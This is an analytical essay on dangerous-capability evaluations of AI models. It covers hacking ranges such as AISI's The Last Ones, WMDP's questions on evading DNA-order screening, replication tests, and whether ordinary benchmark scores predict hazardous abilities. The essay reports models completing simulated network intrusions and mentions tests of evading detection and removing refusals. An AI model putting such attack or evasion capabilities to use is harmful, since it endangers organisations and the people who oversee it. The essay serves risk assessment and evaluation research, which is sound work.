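
### Worst-case framing

Cybench is difficult to classify. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 American executive order that called for benchmarks of cyber risk, but they don't describe an attacker, and the results are as relevant to a company testing its own defences. Their agent also kept only its last three actions and their results in memory, a severe handicap in a task that takes hours. To assess a criminal gang's prospects with Cybench, an evaluator would have to describe the gang and use a better agent.

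RE-Bench addresses the risk that AI systems take over AI research with little human involvement, a risk that involves no attacker. Wijk and colleagues reason that if agents do much worse than experts under equal conditions, the agents probably cannot automate the experts' work. To give the agents a fair chance, the researchers count the best result from several runs. The tasks are smaller and have clearer goals than real research, so failure is stronger evidence that agents cannot do such research than success is that they can.

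The conclusion depends heavily on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Reporting only the two-hour comparison would make the agents look ready to replace researchers. The longer comparisons are more relevant to the threat because full automation would involve projects of weeks or months.

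The Last Ones has a clear attacker but an unusually weak target. No staff or security software respond to the intrusion, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. This caution is appropriate because a test without defenders cannot show whether the attack would succeed against a well-defended organization such as a bank.

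A risk test can omit the worst case when an earlier assessment has already considered it. For example, a developer can compare a new model's benchmark scores with an older model's without imagining an attacker, but the earlier judgement that the older model was safe depended on imagining one.

The three marks separate tests for misuse from tests that rank models, but a test of catastrophic risk also needs a threat model in which the harm is catastrophic. Suppose an airline hires people to spend weeks trying to trick its customer-service chatbot into giving away flights. The airline looks at the worst result rather than the average, and it has promised not to launch the chatbot if any trick works more than once in 1,000 conversations. This test has strong elicitation, a determined adversary and a threshold fixed in advance, but the most the airline can lose is some tickets.

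### Linked decisions

A city council might agree to buy a coding assistant only if it solves 60% of SWE-bench Verified. This test has a decision threshold but doesn't measure anything dangerous, so that mark is not sufficient either. The council and the seller both want a high score, and the seller will do the elicitation at its own expense, whereas a developer facing a safety threshold benefits from a low score.

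SWE-bench Verified was less closely tied to decisions than its origin suggests. OpenAI used it as one of several tests for "medium" risk in model autonomy. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model rated "medium" with safeguards in place, and only a higher rating ruled out release. A higher score could therefore raise a model's rating without changing what OpenAI was allowed to do with it. OpenAI also warned that the tasks covered only a narrow part of what "medium" meant.

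OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* then loosened the connection further by moving long-range autonomy into its research categories, a group of dangers that OpenAI was still studying and that did not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. The 500 tasks did not change, but the consequences of a high score did.

The effort that went into SWE-bench Verified did resemble risk testing, because OpenAI was worried that faulty tasks made models look less capable than they were. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the verified ones. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the checkers had removed impossible ones. Any benchmark builder would want to make this correction, so it doesn't establish that SWE-bench Verified is a risk test, but OpenAI's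 reason for paying so much attention to it is some evidence that it is one.

The Last Ones shows that a risk test does not need a threshold, but it does need somebody who might act differently because of the result. AISI does not decide whether Anthropic may release a model, and it ended its report on Claude Mythos Preview by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. A minister or a hospital's head of security can act on such a result without anyone having fixed a number beforehand. If that person has committed to a threshold, the result is harder to explain away.

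### One set of tasks, two teams

Suppose two teams use the hacking challenges from the worked example. One is ranking models and stops at its first score, 30%, which puts the model third of eight. The other is deciding whether to release the model. It needs the 55% that a month of better elicitation produced, because the developer has promised safeguards if the score reaches 50%.

Neither team can use the other's result directly. If the developer relied on the ranking team's 30%, it would release the model without the safeguards. If the leaderboard showed 55%, the model might come first only because nobody had spent a month on its rivals. The tasks are identical, though, and each team could have used the other's transcripts as raw material.

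They would also disagree about whether the agent may look things up online. MLE-bench forbids agents to look up solutions, and Chan and colleagues disqualify code that closely resembles published answers. The rule makes sense if the score is meant to measure engineering skill, but a real attacker can look up whatever is available. Gekker and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for tests of whether an agent can find software flaws. An agent with internet access may read about the flaw, and without access the test no longer resembles an attack. The ranking team can switch off the internet, while the release team may have to test both with and without it.

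Buyers and risk testers also treat the cost of a score differently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran GAIA with 14 models and two scaffolds. At their high reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% for $666 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122. Most buyers would choose the cheaper model, but a risk tester would want to know what $6,000 could achieve, because $666 is well within an attacker's means.

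Some of the nine tests have been used both to assess risk and to promote or improve models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the test became a standard figure in announcements of new models while the abilities it measured remained important to the company's risk framework. MLE-bench began as a warning and became a target. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) treats it as a major benchmark of engineering skill and describes a method for training models to do better at such work. The paper criticises existing progress because better scaffolds do not improve the model itself. But gains from scaffolds are just as relevant to the risk of automated research, because whoever runs the model can use the scaffold.

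### Tasks that only a threat model would produce

The experiment suggests that the three marks describe how people produce and use a score, and that the tasks are neutral. This is true of several of the nine tests. SWE-bench's bug reports, Kaggle's competitions and Cybench's hacking puzzles existed before anyone gave them to a language model, and GAIA's questions resemble errands for an office assistant.

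WMDP is harder to fit into this view. Li and colleagues first set out the stages of an attack, which for a biological weapon run from the idea through design, building and testing to release. They then had specialists write questions about knowledge an attacker would need along the way. Some concern ways around export controls and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which a professor would have little reason to include in an ordinary biology exam. The threat model also determined what the specialists left out. They mostly avoided defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because developers using the questions to guide unlearning might remove knowledge that keeps laboratories safe.

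ARC Evals' replication tests came from a threat model in the same way.

The Last Ones falls somewhere between these and the borrowed tasks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore built this network out of concern about AI risk. But security companies also build practice networks to train staff, so someone could have written much the same 32 steps without thinking about AI. A more distinctive test would score whether the agent avoids detection, as Gekker and colleagues' threshold for insider attacks requires. AISI plans to build networks with active monitoring and real-time response.

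RE-Bench tests ordinary engineering, which AI companies have good reason to measure for their own purposes. The threat model is the reason for the expensive comparison with 61 experts, which would not be needed to rank agents on a leaderboard.

The neutral-task view therefore holds for general skills such as programming and research, but not for knowledge and behaviour useful mainly for causing harm. No amount of elicitation on SWE-bench would show whether a model knows how to get around DNA screening. To test that, someone has to imagine the attack and write a question about it.

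A score on questions of this kind is still not a risk assessment. As with other proxies, a low WMDP score is better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than a high score is that it has one. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics and found that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted repeated attempts to extract harmful answers. It lists WMDP alongside GPQA, an ordinary science exam, as a test of what a model knows.

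## Would the benchmarks and the elicitation effort have existed anyway?

Specialists wrote WMDP's questions by imagining an attack, so WMDP would probably not exist if nobody had worried about attacks. SWE-bench has no such origin and would probably exist in any case. Most other tests are harder to place, partly because "it would have existed anyway" can mean different things. If nobody had been concerned about catastrophe, the people who make decisions about AI models might have had:

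- the same evidence at the same time, so that their decisions had equally good support;
- the same evidence later, after companies had already released the models it described;
- no such evidence at all, because nobody gathered it or because whoever did kept it private.

A delay matters when models improve quickly. If time horizons double every four months, a result that arrives a year late describes a model whose successors can already handle tasks eight times as long. Researchers can still run a late benchmark on an old model to complete the historical record, but by then the company has made its decision.

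Evidence about a model requires both tasks and a serious attempt to get the model to complete them. So someone who thinks risk testing added little has to believe that researchers would have built the tasks anyway and that companies competing for customers would have done the elicitation.

### The agent benchmarks of 2023

ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself before the model's release in March 2023, earlier than any of that year's well-known agent benchmarks. But academics were already testing agents. ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, dates from 2020, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, dates from 2022.

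*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, June 2023) turned existing sets of programming questions into tasks in which a model can run its code, read the result and try again. Research groups had been using their own set-ups, which made methods hard to compare, and the Princeton team wanted a common one. To show what else the framework could handle, they added hacking puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for students. The paper gives the number of puzzles as 100 in one place and four in another. It presents them as unusually demanding programming tasks and does not discuss attackers.

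A month later, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system for *WebArena*. They wanted to measure progress towards agents that could do people's everyday tasks online, and chose these types of site after analysing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. In August, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models in eight settings, from databases to a card game, to see how close they were to practical use. The paper mentions public interest in AutoGPT and similar programs as background. When Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in October, they argued that older benchmarks had saturated and that developing future models depended on harder ones.

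None of these four papers gives catastrophic risk as a reason for the work. The US National Science Foundation supported both InterCode and SWE-bench, and Oracle also supported SWE-bench. MLAgentBench, in which agents try to improve machine-learning programs, and GAIA also came out in 2023. OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer, followed in 2024.

The dates also give a rough idea of how long a delay might have been. ARC had found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating. Zhou and colleagues published the WebArena paper in July. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), an October survey of the field, gives the success rate of WebArena's best GPT-4 agent as 10.59%. A revised version of the WebArena paper gives 14.41%, compared with 78.24% for computer science students. Liu and colleagues concluded in August that even GPT-4 was not yet usable as a practical agent. Ordinary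 research thus reached a similar conclusion, that GPT-4 was a weak agent, four or five months after its release. Outside academics could hardly have reached it before the release decision, because they presumably had no access to the earlier versions that ARC tested.

This is good circumstantial evidence that agent benchmarks were coming anyway, but it is not proof. Researchers explain their motives in papers to persuade reviewers, and a researcher who worries about dangerous AI may still find it easier to publish a paper about useful agents. The two kinds of work were also less separate than their stated aims suggest. Zhou and colleagues thank the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that later helped to build WMDP, for computing, and they also had support from a US Air Force laboratory and Amazon's cloud business. Outsiders cannot tell whether WebArena would have looked different without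 the Center's help. The October survey, *Evaluating Large Language Models*, discussed ARC Evals' replication tasks in the same section as AgentBench and WebArena, and described the testing of agents as "in its infancy".

### Risk money for ordinary-looking benchmarks

The two kinds of work became harder to separate at the end of 2023, when Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of language-model agents. It wanted tests that could show whether agents could soon replace people in large professions, kill thousands of people or destroy billions of dollars' worth of property, or greatly accelerate research. It considered the existing agent benchmarks too limited. Even if an agent did every WebArena task perfectly, observers could still disagree about how close it was to doing anything consequential.

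The foundation therefore asked for some tasks that would take an expert a few hours or more. It was willing to fund benchmarks that needed human graders, gave different results on different runs, contained only ten or twenty tasks, or cost thousands of dollars per task to run. Most benchmark builders try to avoid all of these, because academic incentives favor tests that other researchers will adopt, and researchers are more likely to adopt a test that is cheap, quick and repeatable.

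By July 2024 it had led to $25 million in grants. Nine of them account for almost half of the money.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | hacking |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | cyber operations |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | cybersecurity |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | judging, replicating and conducting scientific research |
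| Princeton University | $1,045,620 | software engineering |
| University of Illinois | $800,000 | hacking |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | web-based office work |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | data science |
| Straumli | $400,000 | hacking |

About $7.9 million of this $11.7 million went to tests of hacking or cybersecurity. Academics had included hacking in InterCode only as an illustration. A funder worried about catastrophe made it the subject of several well-resourced projects.

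Some recipients had built ordinary agent benchmarks before the call. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project, was an author of both InterCode and SWE-bench. Graham Neubig, who led the project that Open Philanthropy funded at Carnegie Mellon, was an author of WebArena. They would probably have built more benchmarks without the call, but it is much less certain that they would have made them as long or as difficult.

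The connection to Cybench, a test that government institutes later used before model releases, is probable but indirect. Open Philanthropy describes the Stanford grant as support for Percy Liang's work on a benchmark of agents' cybersecurity abilities, but doesn't name Cybench. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* dates the award to July 2024. Stanford researchers published Cybench the same year, so they had probably started before the money arrived. Liang and Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, had both commented on a draft of the call, which suggests that the funder, the universities and the risk testers were already in close touch.

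Other tests, such as RE-Bench, The Last Ones and MLE-bench, came directly from people working on risk. So did SWE-bench Verified, which soon became the standard version of SWE-bench. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, a December 2024 paper about training small models to fix bugs, used it for all its bug-fixing experiments. Companies that want high scores dislike impossible tasks, so somebody would probably have cleaned up SWE-bench eventually. But 93 software developers had to check the tasks, and a university group might have taken longer to find the money.

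The foundation evidently thought that ordinary research had still not filled the gap. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* describes the foundation's second call, which was open until April 2025 and offered grants of up to $5 million, partly for harder benchmarks relevant to global catastrophic risks.

Similar programming tasks would probably have appeared at about the same time, although SWE-bench might have been less reliable. Similar hacking tasks would probably have come later. How much later is a guess, because nobody can observe what the same researchers would have done with other funding.

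### How far competition raised SWE-bench scores

The history of SWE-bench fits well with the belief that competition produces elicitation effort. Scores rose from about 2% to about 80% in less than three years, and people who were not testing for danger did much of the early work on scaffolds.

| Reported | Model | Set-up | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | keyword search, one answer | all 2,294 tasks | 1.96% |
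| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | keyword search, one answer | all 2,294 tasks | 3.79% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | keyword search, one answer | Lite (300 easier tasks) | 2.7% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | best published scaffold | Lite | 28.3% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | one public scaffold | all 2,294 tasks | 16% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | the same scaffold | Verified (500 checked tasks) | 33.2% |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | simple scaffold, 50 messages | Verified | about 33% |
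| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | best public scaffold | Verified | 62.2% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own test, mean of 25 trials | Verified | 80.8% |

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academics test AI models, reports the last score. In 2026 OpenAI also wrote that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability at the frontier.

The rise from 1.96% to 80.8% exaggerates the progress, because the two scores come from different sets of tasks. GPT-4o's score doubled when it moved from the original set to the verified one with the same scaffold. Scores from the same test set are more informative. Replacing Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, with the same search method, almost doubled the score. Replacing the search method with the best scaffold multiplied GPT-4's score on the Lite set by ten. At this early stage, then, scaffolds contributed more than one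 new generation of model did. The table doesn't show how much they contributed over the whole period, because nobody has run the newest models in the original set-up.

The first set-up left a lot of room for improvement. It selected files that shared words with the bug report, and the model had to write its change without running anything. Finding the right files was only part of the problem, because Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8% of the tasks when Jimenez and colleagues gave it exactly the files that the human programmer had edited. They described their methods as the simplest available and encouraged others to try agents. By May 2024, *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) already listed two scaffolds that researchers had built for the job. SWE-agent gives the model an interface designed for working with code, and MAGIS divides planning and programming among several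 agents.

People who built ordinary benchmarks had noticed even earlier that elicitation matters. On InterCode's database questions, GPT-4 succeeded 9.1% of the time with one answer and 73.7% with up to ten turns and feedback from the database. The second figure is somewhat generous, because the program stopped each run as soon as the model got the answer right. Yang and colleagues also found that, compared with simply trying again, the ReAct scaffold raised GPT-3.5's score on the database questions from 47.3% to 58.7% but lowered its score on command-line tasks from 46.5% to 20.5%.

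In WebArena, the prompt told models to stop if they believed a task was impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing the instruction raised GPT-4's overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%. A risk tester would remove it for the same reason, because it caused spurious failures.

Competition does not always push elicitation this far. Liu and colleagues tested the models in AgentBench with only basic step-by-step prompting and no repeated attempts, because this was the easiest, cheapest and most common way to deploy an agent. That made sense for measuring what ordinary users would get. People put months of work into SWE-bench scaffolds because programming agents are valuable products and a high rank attracts attention, and few other benchmarks offer both rewards.

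The competition on SWE-bench also depended partly on risk work, because the later scores all come from the version that OpenAI had prepared with its risk framework in mind. Some people objected that Open Philanthropy's grants to Princeton and Carnegie Mellon went to professors who were also developing agents. Neubig, for example, co-founded a company that builds an open-source programming agent. Open Philanthropy would not fund projects whose main aim was to improve agents, but it accepted that some grantees would improve them while establishing a baseline. It had considered the risk that new benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI and decided that the benefits outweighed it.

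These grants therefore make the comparison less clear, but they probably contributed little to the rise in SWE-bench scores. SWE-agent and MAGIS appeared within seven months of the benchmark, and companies had strong commercial reasons to continue. Competition would very likely have produced most of the elicitation for programming without help from risk testers.

### Testing without a leaderboard

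Gringras and Salahshoor looked at how researchers test AI models when they aren't competing for the highest score. They searched an index of academic publications for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, education, coding or scientific reasoning. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best publicly available model at the time of the test. For this they used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

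Across 12,668 papers, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the frontier, and the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A typical paper therefore tested models considerably weaker than those its readers could already use, yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

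The headline gap is probably too large. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the researchers ran their tests, so the audit had to estimate the date for many others. In the 746 papers that stated the date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the overall figure. The estimated dates may be too late, so that the audit compared some models with rivals that did not yet exist at the time of testing. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful in general and choose newer models. Papers with and without a stated date both used models behind the frontier, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

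Gringras and Salahshoor did not test why researchers use older models. Cost, limited access and slow publication could all contribute. The gap would also widen if the frontier moved faster while researchers' habits stayed the same, so its growth does not necessarily mean that they have become less careful.

The audit covers applied fields rather than leaderboards, so it does not refute the claim that competition produces good elicitation. A hospital researcher who compares a chatbot with doctors can publish the result whether the chatbot does well or badly, and has little reason to spend a month improving its prompts. The audit is evidence of how researchers tend to test models when they don't need the best performance for a leaderboard or a safety decision.

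The gap is also only indirect evidence about elicitation, because it reflects which model the researchers chose, not how hard they worked to get good results from it. A strong scaffold might compensate for some of the difference. The papers seldom include details about elicitation. Among those with full text that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% specified whether reasoning was switched on.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortcomings might combine. If a study gets 95% of the available performance from each of nine choices, such as the model, the tools and the scaffold, it gets 0.95^9, or 63%, of what was possible. At 90% for each choice, it gets 39%. These figures are better read as a warning than as an estimate, because the calculation assumes that the choices are independent. Gringras and Salahshoor note that in practice the choices interact and can compensate for one another.

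### Abilities that nobody sells

Competition gives a company a reason to find out how well its model writes programs, because customers will pay for a model that does it better. It gives much less reason to find out whether the model can help a novice grow a virus, copy itself to a new server or deceive the people who monitor it. A high score on these tests would frighten customers and might require the company to add safeguards, so the commercial incentives are closer to those in the applied fields than to those on a leaderboard.

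Companies would have paid for part of this work anyway, because they want to avoid scandals. They would have tested whether their chatbots help with fraud or give instructions for making explosives. That testing mostly measures whether a model complies with dangerous requests, so a company can be satisfied with a high refusal rate without finding out what a version that never refuses could do. OpenAI tried to find that out for gpt-oss because it was assessing worst-case risk. An outside laboratory could have done the same with an open-weight model, but only the developer can remove the refusals from a closed model or authorise others to do so.

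Hacking is an intermediate case, because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Security companies can sell a model that finds software flaws, so they would have wanted to know which model was best. Booz Allen's index shows that such firms do test models, but also how badly a commercial ranking can go wrong when the testers do not try better tools. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would have paid for much more thorough elicitation, but they would probably have kept the results secret, so a hospital or a regulator would have learned little from them.

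A trial of novices like the one by Hong and colleagues would probably not have been run without concern about biological weapons. Pharmaceutical companies would pay to know whether a model helps trained scientists in the laboratory, but they have no obvious use for a trial of novices. Universities could have run one as research on education, though probably not with tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus.

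The case that the tests would never have existed without concern about catastrophic risk is still circumstantial. It rests on the absence of paying customers, but governments, foundations and the companies' own safety teams already pay for the tests. A defence ministry or an insurer has less reason to commission a study when AISI is already doing one. If nobody had framed the problem as catastrophic risk, an early accident or a foiled attack might have created demand for the same tests later.

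It also matters who would have seen the results. Defenders of public benchmarks argue that the leading companies already have plenty of internal tests, so another public one tells them little but lets everyone else follow their progress. If so, even without risk testing, companies might have had evidence about their models' programming and AI research abilities that outsiders would never have seen. That is plausible because these abilities help a company build its next model, and it has to measure them to improve them. But outsiders cannot inspect the internal tests, and the argument is no reason to expect that companies would have made them for biological weapons or replication.

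## Would ordinary benchmark scores have carried the same information?

Public scores on ordinary benchmarks may already provide much of the information in a company's private test results. If models that do well at mathematics and programming also do well at hacking and virology, a regulator could estimate the dangerous abilities from the ordinary ones, and separate tests for danger would add little.

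### How closely scores move together

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many benchmarks of AI "safety" really measure general ability. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, from school mathematics to medical exams, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then calculated the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most, called the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's general capability score. Finally, they measured how well the ranking of models by this score agreed with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

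| Result | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Correct answers on hazardous biology (WMDP) | 0.88 |
| Correct answers on hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 0.86 |
| Correct answers on hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 0.81 |
| Correct answers on graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three methods) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text adventure games | −0.53 |
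| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues report the WMDP figures with a minus sign because they treated ignorance of weapons as the safe result. Someone who had only the ordinary scores in 2024 could therefore have ranked the models by hazardous knowledge almost correctly. For comparison, the researchers cite a correlation of 0.82 between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams that measure much the same thing.

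General capability predicts behaviour less well. The negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to behave worse, but the relation is weak for jailbreaks. Even the strongest of the three jailbreak correlations, −0.43, accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in rank.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's general index, relies on these correlations to combine many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a reader's notes on Epoch's paper about the index, reports that the index predicted METR's time horizons better than single benchmarks. The typical single benchmark accounted for 62% of the variation in the horizons.

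Researchers disagree about whether one number is enough. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Ilic, which found one general factor in language models' scores, with a study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling).

### Why the next model may break the pattern

The models in Ren and colleagues' study ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Almost any test would put those two in the same order. A regulator usually has to compare the newest few models, which differ much less. Let *r* be the correlation across all models, and *u* the spread of general ability among the newest ones as a fraction of the spread across all of them. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among the newest models is

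r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With *r* at 0.85 and *u* at one third, r′ is 0.47. General ability then accounts for about 22% of the variation in the dangerous ability instead of 72%, even though the underlying relation is the same. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in much the same order.

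Rank correlations also ignore the size of a gain. Suppose four successive models score 140, 145, 150 and 155 on a general index, and 5%, 10%, 15% and 70% on a hacking test. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but a regulator who extended the pattern of the first three models would have expected the fourth to score about 20% on the hacking test. If safeguards become necessary at 50%, the regulator would have wrongly expected the fourth model not to need them.

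The most important uncertainty is why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on many unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. The scores would look much the same either way, but if the contingent explanation is right, the correlation will last only as long as developers keep working on all the abilities at once.

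The same analysis found one component that accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and a much smaller second component that separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general scores implied. The second component was only borderline significant, so it is slight evidence for the contingent world.

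If a model's abilities depend on what its developer trains for, a general score could overstate its ability to help with biological weapons, because developers have little commercial reason to train for that. It could also understate hacking ability if a developer works especially hard on programming agents. General scores are even less reliable for predicting behaviour, since developers deliberately try to change it. If the 2024 pattern had held, GPT-6 Astra would have resisted jailbreaks less well than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's tests Astra refused far more of the requests.

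### The test case of 2026

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an equivalent figure of 4.2 months for METR's general software tasks. Doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months imply that task length grows about 5.9-fold a year in hacking and 7.2-fold a year in software.

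Someone without hacking tests would therefore have been roughly right in February to assume that models' hacking ability was improving as fast as their software ability. That assumption would have been a better guide than the estimate AISI had made three months earlier, although AISI calculated the METR figure afterwards and with more data. Neither trend was exact, and AISI's estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model was left out.

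Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded AISI's trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its test set had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could tell that the model was above the trend but not how far above.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a separate index and estimated how far ahead of the index's trend each model was. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

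Epoch AI's general index showed no comparable jump. Epoch reports that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. On its release day in April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 against a trend value of 160.1. That put it about six weeks ahead of the trend, well within the usual scatter. The standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, slightly below the trend.

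These results don't clearly show hacking ability pulling away from general ability. GPT-5.5's lead in hacking could be as small as one month, which is less than GPT-5.5 Pro's lead on the general index. The jump is much clearer for Mythos Preview, but Epoch's table of general scores does not include that model. Anthropic scored it on a modified version of the index, but those scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because Anthropic added many internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the model's system card.

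Anthropic's published results on ordinary benchmarks showed a large gain. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview beat the best competitor on 17 of 18 benchmarks, and that its median lead on those 17 was 13.1 points. Anthropic ran the tests in its own scaffold, and nobody had independently verified the figures. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a forum post that repeats Anthropic's results, compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

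| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 91.3% | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 65.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 66.6% | 83.1% |

The hacking gain of 16.5 points fell within the range of the programming gains (13.1 to 24.4 points). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly regards hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, and these results fit that view. Someone who saw only the programming scores would have had good reason to suspect that hacking had improved too.

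The same observer could hardly have predicted the size of the improvement. On an in-house Anthropic test of exploiting flaws in Firefox, Mythos Preview scored 84% and Opus 4.6 scored 15.2%. *Firefox 147*, another page of notes on the system card, calls this gap a key reason Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview.

#### How a small gain becomes a large one

A moderate improvement in a model's general ability can sharply raise its success rate on a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, and the agent must complete all of them with one attempt at each. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the attack in 0.9^32, or about 3%, of its runs. At 99% per step, it completes the attack in 0.99^32, or about 72%, of its runs. A benchmark of single steps would record this change as a gain of nine points. Real agents can retry some steps, so these figures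 only illustrate the mechanism.

Something similar may have happened on Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in every attempt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not planted a route through this network, so the models had to find their own. Between GPT-5.6 Sol's release in July and Astra's in early September, Epoch's trend line for general ability rose by only about two points.

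Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The general trend did not indicate that a network built to resist attack would be breached that autumn, and finding out required building one.

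### Would academic hacking benchmarks have shown the jump?

Cybench, the Stanford benchmark, could not have shown any improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 had already solved every challenge that Anthropic runs.

CyberGym did show a gain, but probably understated it. The model is given a description of a known flaw in a program and must write code that uses the flaw to crash the program. Epoch suspects that models often crash the program through a different flaw, which does not count, and that they do so because the instructions are not clear enough about this rule. When Anthropic dropped the rule, frontier models caused a crash at least 95% of the time. A low score can therefore reflect unclear instructions as well as a lack of ability.

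The gap became visible when newer benchmarks appeared. Epoch attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, which is Anthropic's own test of attacks on financial programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Two of these are public benchmarks, and organisations that test for risk built the other two. Epoch published its analysis on 11 June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model, and by then Anthropic had already decided to restrict access.

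Some of the confusion in those two months arose because testers had evaluated an early version of the model that was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking, while the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the early one, and Cooling Tower, a network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

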